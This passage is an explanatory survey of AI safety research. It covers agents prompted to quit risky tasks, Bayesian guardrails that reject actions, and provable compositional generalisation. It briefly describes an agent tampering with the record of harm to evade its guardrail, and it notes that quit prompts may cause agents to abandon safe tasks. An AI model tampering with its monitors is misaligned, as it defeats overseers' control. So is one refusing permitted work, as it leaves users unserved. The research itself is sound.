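Abstaining must also be safe, and whether it is depends on the application. A program that drafts emails can stop, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't, so its developers have to build a fallback, such as pulling over, and show that the fallback is safe in unfamiliar conditions too.

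### Language-model agents that can quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple form of abstention on 12 language models acting as agents. It used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The users' requests are harmless but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

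The experimenters compared three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, the second said the agent could quit at any time, and the third said it must quit in certain situations, such as when it couldn't rule out negative consequences for any available action. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Compared with the first prompt, the third raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Mentioning the option without instructions to use it raised safety by only 0.17. In the Bitcoin example, the agent that was only told about the option noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address anyway, while the agent with explicit instructions stopped and asked. The table shows how much the effect of the third prompt varied.

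| Model | Safety, first prompt | Safety, third prompt | Helpfulness, first prompt | Helpfulness, third prompt | Tasks quit, third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because the six proprietary models lost about 0.10 on average, while the six open ones gained about 0.04.

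Claude 4 Sonnet could quit 72% of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness because its helpfulness was already low and every scenario contained a trap, so quitting was often the right response. The experiment didn't measure how often the same prompt would make agents abandon ordinary, safe tasks. The safety scale also favours quitting, because an agent that takes no risky action gets the full 3 points.

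The prompt is still easy to add and worth trying. However, the scenarios test whether an agent stops when a request is ambiguous or risky, not whether it detects that an input is unfamiliar. An agent that mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one may not quit.

### Rejecting actions with a cautious estimate of harm

A separate guardrail can check each action before the agent takes it, which avoids relying on the agent to stop. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, introduced earlier, describes a guardrail that considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a prior probability, assigned before any observations, and gives every proposed action a probability of harm. As data arrive, Bayes' rule turns the priors into posteriors, so theories that predict the data well gain probability. The table shows an example with three theories and one proposed action.

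| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 8% | 30% | 0.0240 |
| C | 2% | 90% | 0.0180 |

The products sum to 4.3%, which is the average probability of harm, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action if it used the average. The cautious version picks theory B, which has the largest product, and uses B's probability of harm, 30%. That is above the limit, so it rejects the action.

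The paper proves that if the observations are independent and identically distributed, the cautious figure is, from some point on, at least as high as the true probability of harm. This is because the true theory's posterior tends to 100%, so eventually another theory can have a larger product only if it gives a higher probability of harm. But the theorem does not give a way to calculate when that point comes, so a developer can't tell whether the guardrail has enough data.

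An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns produces data that are not identically distributed. The true theory's posterior may then never approach 100%, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its prior. The guardrail for this case goes through the theories from the most to the least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those before it, then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it kept. In the example, it would keep A and B if α were 5%, and all three if α were 1%.

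If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the probability of harm, at any step or for any action. This guarantee can require a tiny α. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a δ of 5%, α must be below 0.00005, so the guardrail has to take very improbable theories into account.

In the paper's experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. The hidden variables had 1,024 possible settings. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average.

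Considering several theories also helps if an agent could tamper with the record of harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when the system records it. The two agree on all data until the recording first fails, much like "green" and "grue" before time t, so the data can't rule out either of them. With a small enough α, the guardrail is very likely to keep both. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can reject even the agent's first attempt to tamper.

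All of these results require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an undated forum draft, argues that this makes the guarantee circular, because checking the condition would require verifying that the system's picture of the world is adequate in every respect that affects harm, which is most of the original safety problem. The draft also claims that if the condition fails, the guarantee does not hold even approximately.

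That last claim is a little too strong. With independent, identically distributed data, the posterior can still concentrate on the candidates whose predictions are closest to the truth. But a theory can predict ordinary observations very well and still be wrong about a rare harm. Suppose two drugs are dangerous only in combination, no patient in the data has taken both, and every candidate theory treats their effects as separate. More data of the same kind would make the guardrail more confident in those theories, and it could approve a prescription for both drugs.

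## When predictions for new combinations of known parts are provably correct

Records of two drugs taken separately do not determine what the drugs will do together. But if the rule for combining their effects is known, one can sometimes prove that a model will be correct on combinations absent from its training data.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a theorem of this kind. They write the process that produces the data as

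f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Here z₁ to z_K describe the K parts of a case. Each component function φ_k turns the description of one part into that part's contribution, and the composition function C combines the contributions. In the paper's main example, a case is a picture of two simple shapes, called sprites. The description z₁ gives the first sprite's position, shape, size and colour, φ₁ draws that sprite on its own canvas, and C lays one canvas over the other.

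Any function f fits this form if C is f itself and every φ_k returns its input unchanged, so the form alone does not restrict f. The restriction comes from assuming that C is known, which in this trivial case would mean already knowing f. The theorem is useful when C is simple and the component functions are complicated. With sprites, for example, C only overlays the images, which is easier than drawing them.

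### What the theorem requires

The model must have the same form and the same C as the true process, but it learns its own component functions. The theorem has four further conditions:

- Every value of a part that occurs in use also occurs in training, though not necessarily with the same partners.
- Each value of a part occurs in training with enough different partners to reveal the part's whole contribution.
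- The functions are smooth enough for their slopes to determine them.
- In at least one training case, the model's component functions give the true contributions.

If the model then matches the true process on every case the training distribution can produce, it also matches on every combination of the parts' values. This worst-case guarantee has an error limit of zero, and it depends only on which combinations can occur in training, not on how often they occur. The last condition is a technicality of the proof, and the experiments worked without anyone checking that it held.

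The proof is easiest to follow with two parts and an additive C, so that f(z₁, z₂) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂). Changing z₁ slightly while z₂ stays the same changes only φ₁, so the slope of f in the direction of z₁ is the slope of φ₁, whatever z₂ is. Since every value of z₁ occurs in training, the data determine this slope everywhere, and adding up the slopes gives φ₁ apart from an unknown constant. The same reasoning gives φ₂, and a single training case then determines the sum of the two constants.

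Suppose the price of a square tile is the square of its side length s plus three times its glaze thickness t. The training set has tiles with sides from 1 to 5 and glaze about 1 thick, and tiles with sides of about 2 and glaze from 1 to 4 thick. The slopes of the price in the first group give the s² term, and those in the second give the 3t term, up to a constant. A tile with side 2 and thickness 1 costs 7, which is 4 + 3, so the constant is zero. A tile with side 5 and thickness 4 must then cost 25 + 12 = 37, although no large tile in training had thick glaze. The theorem does not cover a tile with side 6, because no training tile was that large.

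### Parts that hide each other

With other composition functions, a change in one part's contribution may not show in the output. In a picture, for example, the foreground sprite hides whatever is behind it. If that sprite were in the bottom left corner of every training picture, a model could draw anything behind it and still fit the training data perfectly. The errors would appear only when the sprite moved.

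The second condition, which Wiedemer and colleagues call sufficient support, rules this out. For each value of part k, there must be a finite set of training cases with that value for which

rank Σ ∂C/∂φ_k = M

The sum runs over those cases, and M is the number of values in the part's contribution, such as the brightness of each of its pixels. Each term is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the contribution. If the sum has rank M, every such change affects the output in at least one of the cases. This condition holds for the sprites if each background sprite appears with two foreground sprites that share no pixels, because every background pixel is then visible at least once.

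Information can also disappear in other ways. Rotating a circle does not change how it looks, and a microphone that has reached its maximum level does not register a second sound. Wiedemer and colleagues tested a model on pictures of a single shape with varying rotation, colour and blur. Strong blur makes a square look round, which hides its rotation. When the training pictures showed different rotations only under strong blur, the model reproduced colours but not rotations correctly in new combinations. It learned both when the training pictures also showed different rotations with less blur.

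### The sprite experiment

The main experiment compared two models with about the same number of parameters. The compositional model had a separate network for each sprite and a fixed rule for overlaying their outputs. The monolithic model was a single network that received both descriptions and produced the whole picture. Each model trained on 100,000 pictures.

In the most important training set, one sprite always had a standard configuration while the other varied freely. The foreground sprite had two standard configurations in different places, so that it did not always hide the same pixels. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect pictures and 0 for a model that does no better than always drawing the average picture.

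| Training pictures | Model | R², familiar combinations | R², all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Monolithic | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Random combinations | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| One sprite standard | Monolithic | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One sprite standard | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| One sprite standard, some positions missing | Compositional | 0.954 | 0.895 |
| Two similar sprites | Compositional | 0.954 | 0.945 |
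| Two very similar sprites | Compositional | 0.867 | 0.589 |

The monolithic model could draw both sprites well when it trained on random combinations, so it had enough capacity. When one sprite was always standard in the training pictures, the model fitted those pictures but did worse on the full set than always predicting the average picture would, while the compositional model's performance barely dropped.

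The model failed when the conditions for provable correctness were not met. When some positions of one sprite were missing from training, the errors were mostly at those positions. When the two sprites were always very similar in training, they were also close together, so part of the background sprite was never visible.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In another version of the model, each sprite pixel had a colour and a degree of transparency. No training set can satisfy the second condition for this version, because the colour of a fully transparent pixel never affects the picture. This version still scored 0.979 on all combinations.

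The experimenters gave the compositional model the overlay rule and gave both models correct descriptions of the sprites. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of supplying the right structure. The next section discusses whether ordinary networks find such structure themselves. None of the networks fitted its training pictures perfectly, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The small drop from 0.957 to 0.951 suggests that a good fit can be enough, but Wiedemer and colleagues leave open how large the error on new combinations can be when the fit is imperfect.

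### Images without labels

*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2024) studies autoencoders, which learn from pictures alone, without labels for the objects in them. An encoder turns each picture into several short lists of numbers, called slots, and a decoder turns the slots back into a picture. Training penalises differences between the original picture and the copy. Ideally, each slot describes one object.

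The proof assumes that each pixel depends on at most one object, which excludes overlapping objects and shadows. It also assumes that the pixels of an object share information, so that the object cannot be split between two slots. The training pictures must show every configuration of each object, and the set of combinations they show must be convex, meaning it has no holes or dents.

The decoder must be additive, meaning that it draws a separate picture for each slot and sums them. It must also follow the rule of one object per pixel on the training pictures. Under these conditions, each slot describes exactly one object in the training pictures, and the decoder also draws new combinations correctly, because what it draws for one slot doesn't depend on the others.

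The encoder has no such structure. It takes the whole picture as input, so a picture of a new combination lies outside its training support. Suppose a triangle and a circle are always at similar heights in training. An encoder could output both heights correctly when they are close and meaningless values when they are far apart, and testing it on the training pictures would not reveal the problem.

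To repair this, Wiedemer and colleagues use the decoder to make training examples for the encoder:

1. Encode two training pictures.
2. Build a new list of slots z′ by taking each slot at random from one picture or the other.
3. Decode z′ into a picture, which may show a new combination.
4. Encode that picture and penalise the squared difference between the result and z′.

With ĝ for the encoder and f̂ for the decoder, the average penalty is the consistency loss:

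L_cons = E‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖²

Because the decoder draws new combinations correctly, z′ correctly describes the picture in step 3. This gives the encoder labelled examples that nobody had to collect. If the reconstruction loss and the consistency loss both reach zero, the whole autoencoder is provably correct on all combinations.

The table shows the effect on Slot Attention, an existing model of this type. Each picture showed two sprites that did not overlap. The first column of scores measures how well the slots described the true objects, and the second measures how well the model copied the picture. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 on both.

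| Version of Slot Attention | R² of slots, new combinations | R² of pictures, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a fixed starting point | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Making the decoder additive helped very little on its own, because the encoder still failed on new combinations. The last change was needed because Slot Attention normally starts from random slots. Encoding the same picture twice can therefore give different results, which makes the consistency loss hard to minimise.

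This theorem removes the 2023 theorem's requirement for labels, but it excludes overlap, whereas the 2023 theorem allows one object to hide another. Mixing slots at random also makes less sense in richer scenes, because the result might have two backgrounds and no foreground.

### From an exact answer to a bound

Few real processes are exactly additive, but a prediction can still be useful if the interaction is small. Consider a table with one factor in the rows and another in the columns, and write each cell as

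f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + r(a, b)

The terms u and v are the additive contributions, and the residual r is what they leave out. Assume that no residual is larger than ε in either direction. Three cells are known: the baseline f(0, 0), A alone f(1, 0) and B alone f(0, 1). The additive prediction for A and B together is

p = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)

When p is subtracted from the true value, all the u and v terms cancel:

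f(1, 1) − p = r(1, 1) − r(1, 0) − r(0, 1) + r(0, 0)

Each of the four residuals is at most ε in size, so the error is at most 4ε. If the baseline is 10, A alone gives 14, and B alone gives 7, the prediction is 14 + 7 − 10 = 11. With ε = 0.5, the true value lies between 9 and 13.

This interval cannot be made narrower without further assumptions. Suppose the additive parts of the four cells are 9.5 for the baseline, 14.5 for A, 7.5 for B and 12.5 for both. If the residuals are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, the known cells are again 10, 14 and 7, but the combination is 13.

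A learned model adds its own error. If an additive model is within η of the true value in each of the three known cells, its prediction for the fourth is within 4ε + 3η of the true value. With ε = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the error is at most 2.3. This bound extends the exact result to imperfect fits, but only when C is additive.

The bound also gets weaker as more factors change at once. If K factors change and only the baseline and the K single changes are known, the prediction is the sum of the single results minus K − 1 times the baseline. The same cancellation leaves 2K residuals, so the error is at most 2Kε. For ten factors and ε = 0.5, the bound is 10, which may be larger than the effects.

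### Why the known cells do not reveal ε

A perfect fit to single effects is no evidence that interactions are small, because an additive rule can fit any three numbers exactly. For the cells 10, 14 and 7, a baseline of 10, an effect of +4 for A and an effect of −3 for B leave no residual. The fit would be just as exact if A and B together gave 1,000, in which case ε would have to be at least 247.25.

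The three cells do not show that addition is the right rule. If effects multiply, A raises the baseline by 40% and B lowers it by 30%, so the prediction for both is 10 × 1.4 × 0.7 = 9.8 instead of 11. Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, so the choice of scale is part of the assumption about C.

Measured combinations can disprove a proposed ε. If the baseline is still 10, A alone gives 14, another factor D alone gives 12, and the two together give 20, then the additive prediction is 16 and the error is 4. Any ε for a table that includes these cells must be at least 1. But no matter how many measured combinations are nearly additive, the factors in an unmeasured one may still interact strongly.

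Knowing the mechanism can give a limit that holds for every cell in the table. For example, a price list may cap the surcharge for any combination of shape and glaze. Without such knowledge, a laboratory can measure combinations drawn at random from the table and use conformal prediction, described in the previous section, to get a weaker, statistical guarantee for other randomly drawn combinations. With a 90% guarantee, the 10% of combinations it misses could include all of the few dangerous drug pairs in the table.

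### Interactions from single-factor data

A different assumption makes it possible to predict interactions without measuring any combination. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) uses the random variation of outcomes as well as their averages. Suppose outcomes without any drug range from 9 to 11, and drugs A and B each raise the average from 10 to 20 when given alone. These averages fit both an additive rule, which gives 30 for the pair, and a multiplicative rule, which gives 40.

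The spread may distinguish the two rules. If outcomes with A alone range from 19 to 21, A seems to have added 10 to every outcome. If they range from 18 to 22, A seems to have doubled every outcome, including the random variation. If B also seems to double every outcome, that would support a prediction of 40.

The general model is

Y = Σ f_j(X_j) + Σ g_k(β_k · X + h_k(ε))

Y is the outcome, X lists the amounts of the factors, and ε is random noise here rather than the limit on residuals. The functions f_j form the additive part. Each g_k is a curved function of a weighted sum of several factors, so it produces an interaction. The noise enters inside g_k, so it shifts the weighted sum much as another factor would. Data on one factor at a time therefore contain information about g_k at values the factor alone would not reach.

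Šola and colleagues prove that if two models of this form give the same distribution of outcomes for each factor alone, they also agree on all combinations within the observed ranges. The proof assumes that the total interaction part increases with the noise, that the noise terms are unbounded, and that each g_k is built from exponentials and polynomials but is not itself a polynomial. It also assumes that no two interaction terms involve the same set of factors and that their noise terms grow at different rates.

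The least secure assumption is probably that noise and drugs act through the same curve. In the example, the spread could also double because the instrument is less precise at high readings. The drugs might then be additive, which would make the prediction of 40 wrong.

The tests on real drugs gave mixed results. Šola and colleagues trained their model on single cancer drugs and tested it on combinations. The table shows mean squared errors divided by the variance of the training outcomes.

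| Data set | Drugs | Interaction model | Additive neural model | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil | 38 | 1.05 | 1.68 | 2.52 |
| ALMANAC | 101 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The interaction model did much better than the additive one on the first data set and somewhat worse on the second. Nobody could have calculated these errors from the single-drug data alone. The trained networks also did not enforce all the assumptions of the theorem, so even the good result is evidence for the method rather than an instance of the guarantee. (A later section compares additive and learned predictions for genes.)

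### When the composition function must be learned

In language and many other domains, nobody can write down C. One option is to build a general form of composition into the network and learn the rest. In category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how maps combine, a functor F is a translation that preserves composition:

F(h after g) = F(h) after F(g)

*Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) applies this idea to network design. If a network that translates commands into robot movements is a functor, its output for "turn left, then walk" is always its output for "turn left" followed by its output for "walk", even if the two commands never occurred together in training. The network's structure guarantees this, but the movements are right only if the task has the same structure, meaning that the correct response to a sequence of commands is the correct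 response to each command, in order. This condition fails if the robot should walk more slowly after a turn.

A weaker assumption is that the designer knows which steps depend on which inputs, but not what the steps compute. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives three conditions for this situation:

- The network's steps are connected in the same way as the steps of some correct procedure.
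- If a step gives the same output in two training cases, the correct procedure does too.
- Each step uses as few different outputs as possible on the training data.

Li also requires that every step of the correct procedure rece 
ives only inputs that occurred in training. Under these conditions, a network that is correct on all training cases is also correct on the new combinations.

Li's example has three binary inputs. The correct procedure first checks whether x₁ and x₂ differ, writing 1 if they do and 0 if not, and then compares the result with x₃ in the same way. Six of the eight cases are in the training set:

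| x₁, x₂ | Answer if x₃ = 0 | Answer if x₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | unseen (correct: 1) | 0 |
| 1, 1 | unseen (correct: 0) | 1 |

Suppose the network's first step takes only x₁ and x₂ as input, and its second step takes only the first step's output and x₃. The first step must give different outputs for the top two rows, because their answers differ. If it has only two possible outputs, it must give the third row the same output as the second, since both rows have the answer 0 when x₃ = 1. The second step then treats these two rows alike and correctly gives 1 for the unseen case. By the same reasoning, the fourth row must share its output with the first.

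Without the limit, the first step could use four different outputs, one for each row. The second step would receive an input that never occurred in training, so the training data would not determine its answer. The choice of training cases also matters. If the two cases in the top rows with x₃ = 1 are missing, the rule "answer x₂" fits the remaining four cases but is wrong on both missing ones.

A network that met all the conditions was right on both unseen cases in all five runs. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Li removed the connections, the limit on outputs or the two training cases. This is a clear illustration, but with only two test cases it is not evidence about larger problems.

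Li describes the conditions as both necessary and sufficient, but their necessity depends on the added assumption that a network can generalise only if each of its steps receives inputs that occurred in training. Li acknowledges possible exceptions, and built-in addition is one. In the tile example, adding 25 and 12 gave the right price even though those two numbers had never occurred together.

In *What makes Models Compositional?*, Ram, Klinger and Gray (2024) also take the connections as given, but they derive a statistical bound instead of an exact result. It limits the difference between a model's average error on its training data and on new inputs. The bound grows with the largest influence that any one part of an input can have on the output. Suppose each step can double a change in its input. In a chain that reads eight words, a change in the first word passes through seven steps,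 so it can grow by a factor of 2⁷ = 128. In a balanced tree, the change passes through three steps and can grow only by a factor of 8. The bound covers average error on new inputs of the same general kind, so it does not ensure that any particular new combination is correct.

The connections may be unknown. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that generates pictures from text and was trained without any pictures of a peacock eating rice. Adding a picture of a peacock to a picture of rice is not enough, because the two concepts interact when the bird pecks at the rice. But a peacock has a beak, and the model may have learned from pictures of chickens how a beak interacts with rice.

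Kong and colleagues represent a picture as the result of several levels of hidden variables, from "peacock" through "beak" down to the pixels. They prove that a model which matches the true process on the training combinations can also generate a new combination if, for each hidden variable, some training combination covers all the values that its direct causes can take. Different variables may rely on different training combinations, so a model could generate a pecking peacock by learning pecking from pictures of chickens and the tail from other pictures of peacocks. The interactions between variables need not be additive.

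The condition is easier to meet if each variable has few direct causes. Two causes with ten possible values each have 100 combinations of values, while five have 100,000. The condition also excludes entirely new interactions. If peacocks held rice in a way that no other bird did, no amount of data about chickens would help predict it.

A second theorem gives conditions under which pictures and their descriptions determine the hidden variables and their connections. The picture must preserve all the information in the hidden variables, and variables on the same level must affect each other only through the levels above. Changes in a higher level must also affect the variables below it in sufficiently different ways. These conditions are difficult to check for real photographs.

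Kong and colleagues based an image generator on these ideas. It scored 79.3 on a benchmark of 1,065 prompts with several objects, compared with 63.2 for Stable Diffusion v1.5, the model they started from. However, they also replaced the text encoder and trained the model on detailed descriptions of parts of each picture, and these changes may account for much of the gain. When they removed the penalty meant to keep interactions sparse, some of the benchmark's scores fell and others rose.

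## Whether trained networks learn to recombine known parts

The theorems in the previous section assume that a designer supplies at least part of the structure. Most networks receive only data, and researchers have long debated whether data alone can teach a network to recombine what it knows. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They argued that there was no reason to expect this of neural networks, because a network could learn one sentence without the other.

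In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the networks learned "jump" only on its own but saw other verbs in many combinations. They failed on almost every new command that contained "jump", such as "jump twice". In 2023, Lake and Baroni used a form of meta-learning, training a network on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of the words changed from task to task. This network handled new commands with "jump" almost perfectly, but still failed when a command required a longer output than any in training. Networks can therefore learn to recombine known parts, but whether they do depends on the data and the training.

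### Sums of familiar parts

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) works out this dependence for kernel models. A kernel model turns each input into a fixed list of features and learns only a weight for each feature. Very wide networks behave much like kernel models because their features hardly change during training.

The theory gives the model a good start, because the features already separate the parts. The similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a green circle. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the output is then a sum of values, one for each part and each combination of parts that occurred in training. For inputs with two parts, a and b:

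Familiar pair: f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + w(a, b)

New pair: f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)

The term w lets the model fit any training data, including interactions. New pairs have no such term, so the predictions for them are additive, even though nobody built addition into the model.

A model that scores a pair by adding a separate value for each item, u(first) + v(second), cannot make some simple inferences. Suppose training shows that A matches B, B matches C, D matches E and E matches F, but B does not match E. A person can infer that A matches C and D matches F, while A does not match F and D does not match C. The model would need high scores for the first two pairs and low scores for the last two, which is impossible because the scores in each set add up to u(A) + v(C) + u(D) + v(F). The model can infer order, however. If A is larger than B and B is larger than C, it can give each item a rank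 and subtract one rank from the other, which is an additive rule.

More is possible when inputs have three parts, because the network may have already seen two of them together. Suppose the tile factory sorts by shape during the day, sending circles left and squares right, and by colour at night, sending red tiles left and green tiles right.

| Tile | Day (by shape) | Night (by colour) |
|---|---|---|
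| Red circle | left | left |
| Green square | right | right |
| Green circle | left | right |
| Red square (unseen) | right | left |

The model can sort red squares correctly by using one value for "day and square" and another for "night and red", since both pairs occurred in training. But other sets of values also fit the training data, and the model may learn one of those instead.

### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

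A model can fail to recombine known parts even when the task is addition. Suppose it has to add two numbers from −4 to 4, shown as symbols whose values it must learn, and trains on every pair that contains a zero. It can store the answer to (4, 0) in the value of the symbol "4" or in the value of the whole pair. Training favours many small weights over a few large ones, so the model splits the answer between the two in proportion to how strongly its features represent each. If the features represent the symbol twice as strongly as the pair, two thirds of the answer goes to the symbol. For the new pair (4, 2), the model then adds two thirds of 4 to two thirds of 2 and gives 4 instead of 6.

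Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. For tasks of this kind, in which the values average zero, the model multiplies every correct answer for a new pair by

m = p × S / (1 + (p − 2) × S)

Here p is the number of values that occur with every partner in training, and S is the strength of one part's features divided by the total strength of the features for both parts and the pair. In the example, S is 0.4 and p is 1, so m is 0.67. If p is 4, m rises to 0.89. It reaches 1 only if S is 0.5, which means the features do not represent pairs at all.

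The second failure, shortcut bias, can occur in the tile table. The rule "left by day, right at night" is correct in four of the six training cases, and the model can memorise the other two, but the rule is wrong for both unseen cases. In a larger version of this task, each kernel model sorted either all or none of the new cases correctly, depending on its depth and unit type.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary deep networks on pairs of handwritten digits and small photographs. In the addition task, the networks' answers for new pairs were again roughly proportional to the correct ones but too small. The shortfall was larger when the two digits were close together in the picture and smaller when training included more combinations. In the hardest version of the sorting task, the networks did worse than chance.

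These experiments used only tasks that a kernel model can solve in principle. They support the two failure modes, but they don't show that deep networks can't learn matching. A deep network can change its features during training, whereas the theorem assumes they stay fixed.

### When concepts add up inside a network

An embedding is the list of numbers with which a network represents an input. Embeddings are linearly factored if each is a sum of vectors, one for each factor value in the input, such as a vector for "green" plus a vector for "circle". Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, prove that if embeddings are linearly factored, two combinations per value are enough to learn a classifier that is correct on all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations are enough to learn to classify the other 80 correctly.

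This works through the same kind of cancellation as the additive predictions in the previous section:

green circle = green square − red square + red circle

A linear classifier that gives exactly the right scores to the three inputs on the right must also give the right scores to the green circle. Longer chains like this reach the other cells if the seen cells link all the values. If five colours occurred only with five of the shapes, and the other five colours only with the other shapes, no chain would reach a combination of a colour from one group and a shape from the other. The vectors must also be nearly independent of each other. In the example, the 20 vectors have to span 19 dimensions, which gets harder as the number of values grows.

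The follow-up paper *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) argues for the converse, that if a model generalises to all combinations, its embeddings must be linearly factored and changes in different factors must be at right angles to each other.

An example with four tiles, each embedded as two numbers, shows why right angles are needed. Suppose changing red to green adds (1, 0) to the embedding and changing circle to square adds (1, 1), so the two changes are not at right angles.

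| Tile | Embedding | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | yes |
| Green circle | (1, 0) | yes |
| Green square | (2, 1) | yes |
| Red square | (1, 1) | no |

Standard training tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two colours. Here, with that boundary, the classifier labels a tile green if its first number is above 0.5, so it wrongly labels the red square green. If the change of shape added (0, 1) instead, the red square would be at (0, 1) and the same boundary would classify it correctly.

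The proof assumes that each factor has two values, that the encoder producing the embeddings is fixed, and that gradient descent with a standard loss trains a linear classifier on those embeddings. It also assumes that the classifier is correct on every combination after training on any permitted training set, and that it gives the same probabilities whichever set it trained on. For k factors, a permitted set can be as small as one case plus k others that each differ from it in one factor.

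The condition on probabilities is probably the most restrictive, because small departures from a right angle can change the probabilities without changing any label. If the change of shape added (0.2, 1), the classifier in the example would still label the red square correctly. The word "requires" in the paper's title therefore describes an ideal, and a model can be useful without meeting it exactly.

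The embeddings of trained vision models are partly additive. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of one vector per factor value explained about 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the embeddings, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine similarity between changes in different factors was about 0.1 (0 means a right angle), compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models whose embeddings were closer to additive were also more accurate on unseen combinations, but this correlation does not show that making a model's embeddings more additive would improve its accuracy.

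### More pictures or more combinations

Networks generally don't learn additive embeddings from a few combinations, which limits the usefulness of the 2025 theorem. Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch on different shares of the possible combinations of two factors and found three phases.

| Combinations in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Features |
|---|---|---|
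| Under 10% | about chance | do not reliably identify even single factors |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% | identify single factors, but are only partly additive |
| Over 75% | above 90% on most data sets | close to additive |

In a ten-by-ten grid, the theorem requires training on 20% of the cells, but the networks' features became strongly additive only after training on more than 75%. The networks' results also look somewhat better than they should, because the experimenters used the test cases to choose the best version of each network.

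Training on four times as many pictures of the same combinations helped little, and accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on familiar ones. This is limited evidence against scale, because each value of one factor in that experiment occurred with only one value of the other, as if camels always stood on sand, so more pictures could not separate the two.

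Web data sets usually gain new combinations as they grow, but even LAION-400M, with about 400 million captioned pictures, contains few or no examples of many plausible ones, such as a melted apple. Pre-training on large data sets helped in the experiments by Uselis and colleagues, but no pre-trained model was perfect. When they estimated each value's vector from two combinations, the best model was more than 90% accurate on some factors and much worse on others. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes.

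In their comparison of more than 5,000 models, described earlier, Camposampiero and colleagues found that pre-trained models generally did worse than models trained from scratch. Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not help either. Their result may differ from that of Uselis and colleagues because Uselis and colleagues kept the pre-trained features fixed, while Camposampiero and colleagues trained the whole network further, which can change its features.

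Architecture made a larger difference. The best models had a separate network for each factor, so that learning about colour could not affect the features for shape. They were about 21 percentage points more accurate on average than the best ordinary architecture, but the additional networks made them several times as large. A smaller design separates only the first layer and shares the rest. The table compares all three designs, each based on the same standard network, on four image data sets. An answer counts as correct only if every factor is right.

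| Design | Extra parameters | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 41.6% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Separate first layers | 6% to 16% | 54.0% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| Separate networks | 300% to 600% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 54.0% |

Both designs require training labels for every factor. Even with those labels and a separate network for each factor, fewer than half the answers on Cars3D were fully correct.

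### Image generators and their training objectives

Generating a new combination requires more than recognising one, because the model has to produce every detail. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained generators on four combinations of gender, hair colour and smile, then asked for other combinations. The diffusion model DiT produced a convincing blond man who was not smiling, while another model, MaskGIT, produced a badly distorted face.

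The two models differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues also tested two intermediate designs, using simple shapes.

| Model | Fills in hidden patches | Predicts | New combinations |
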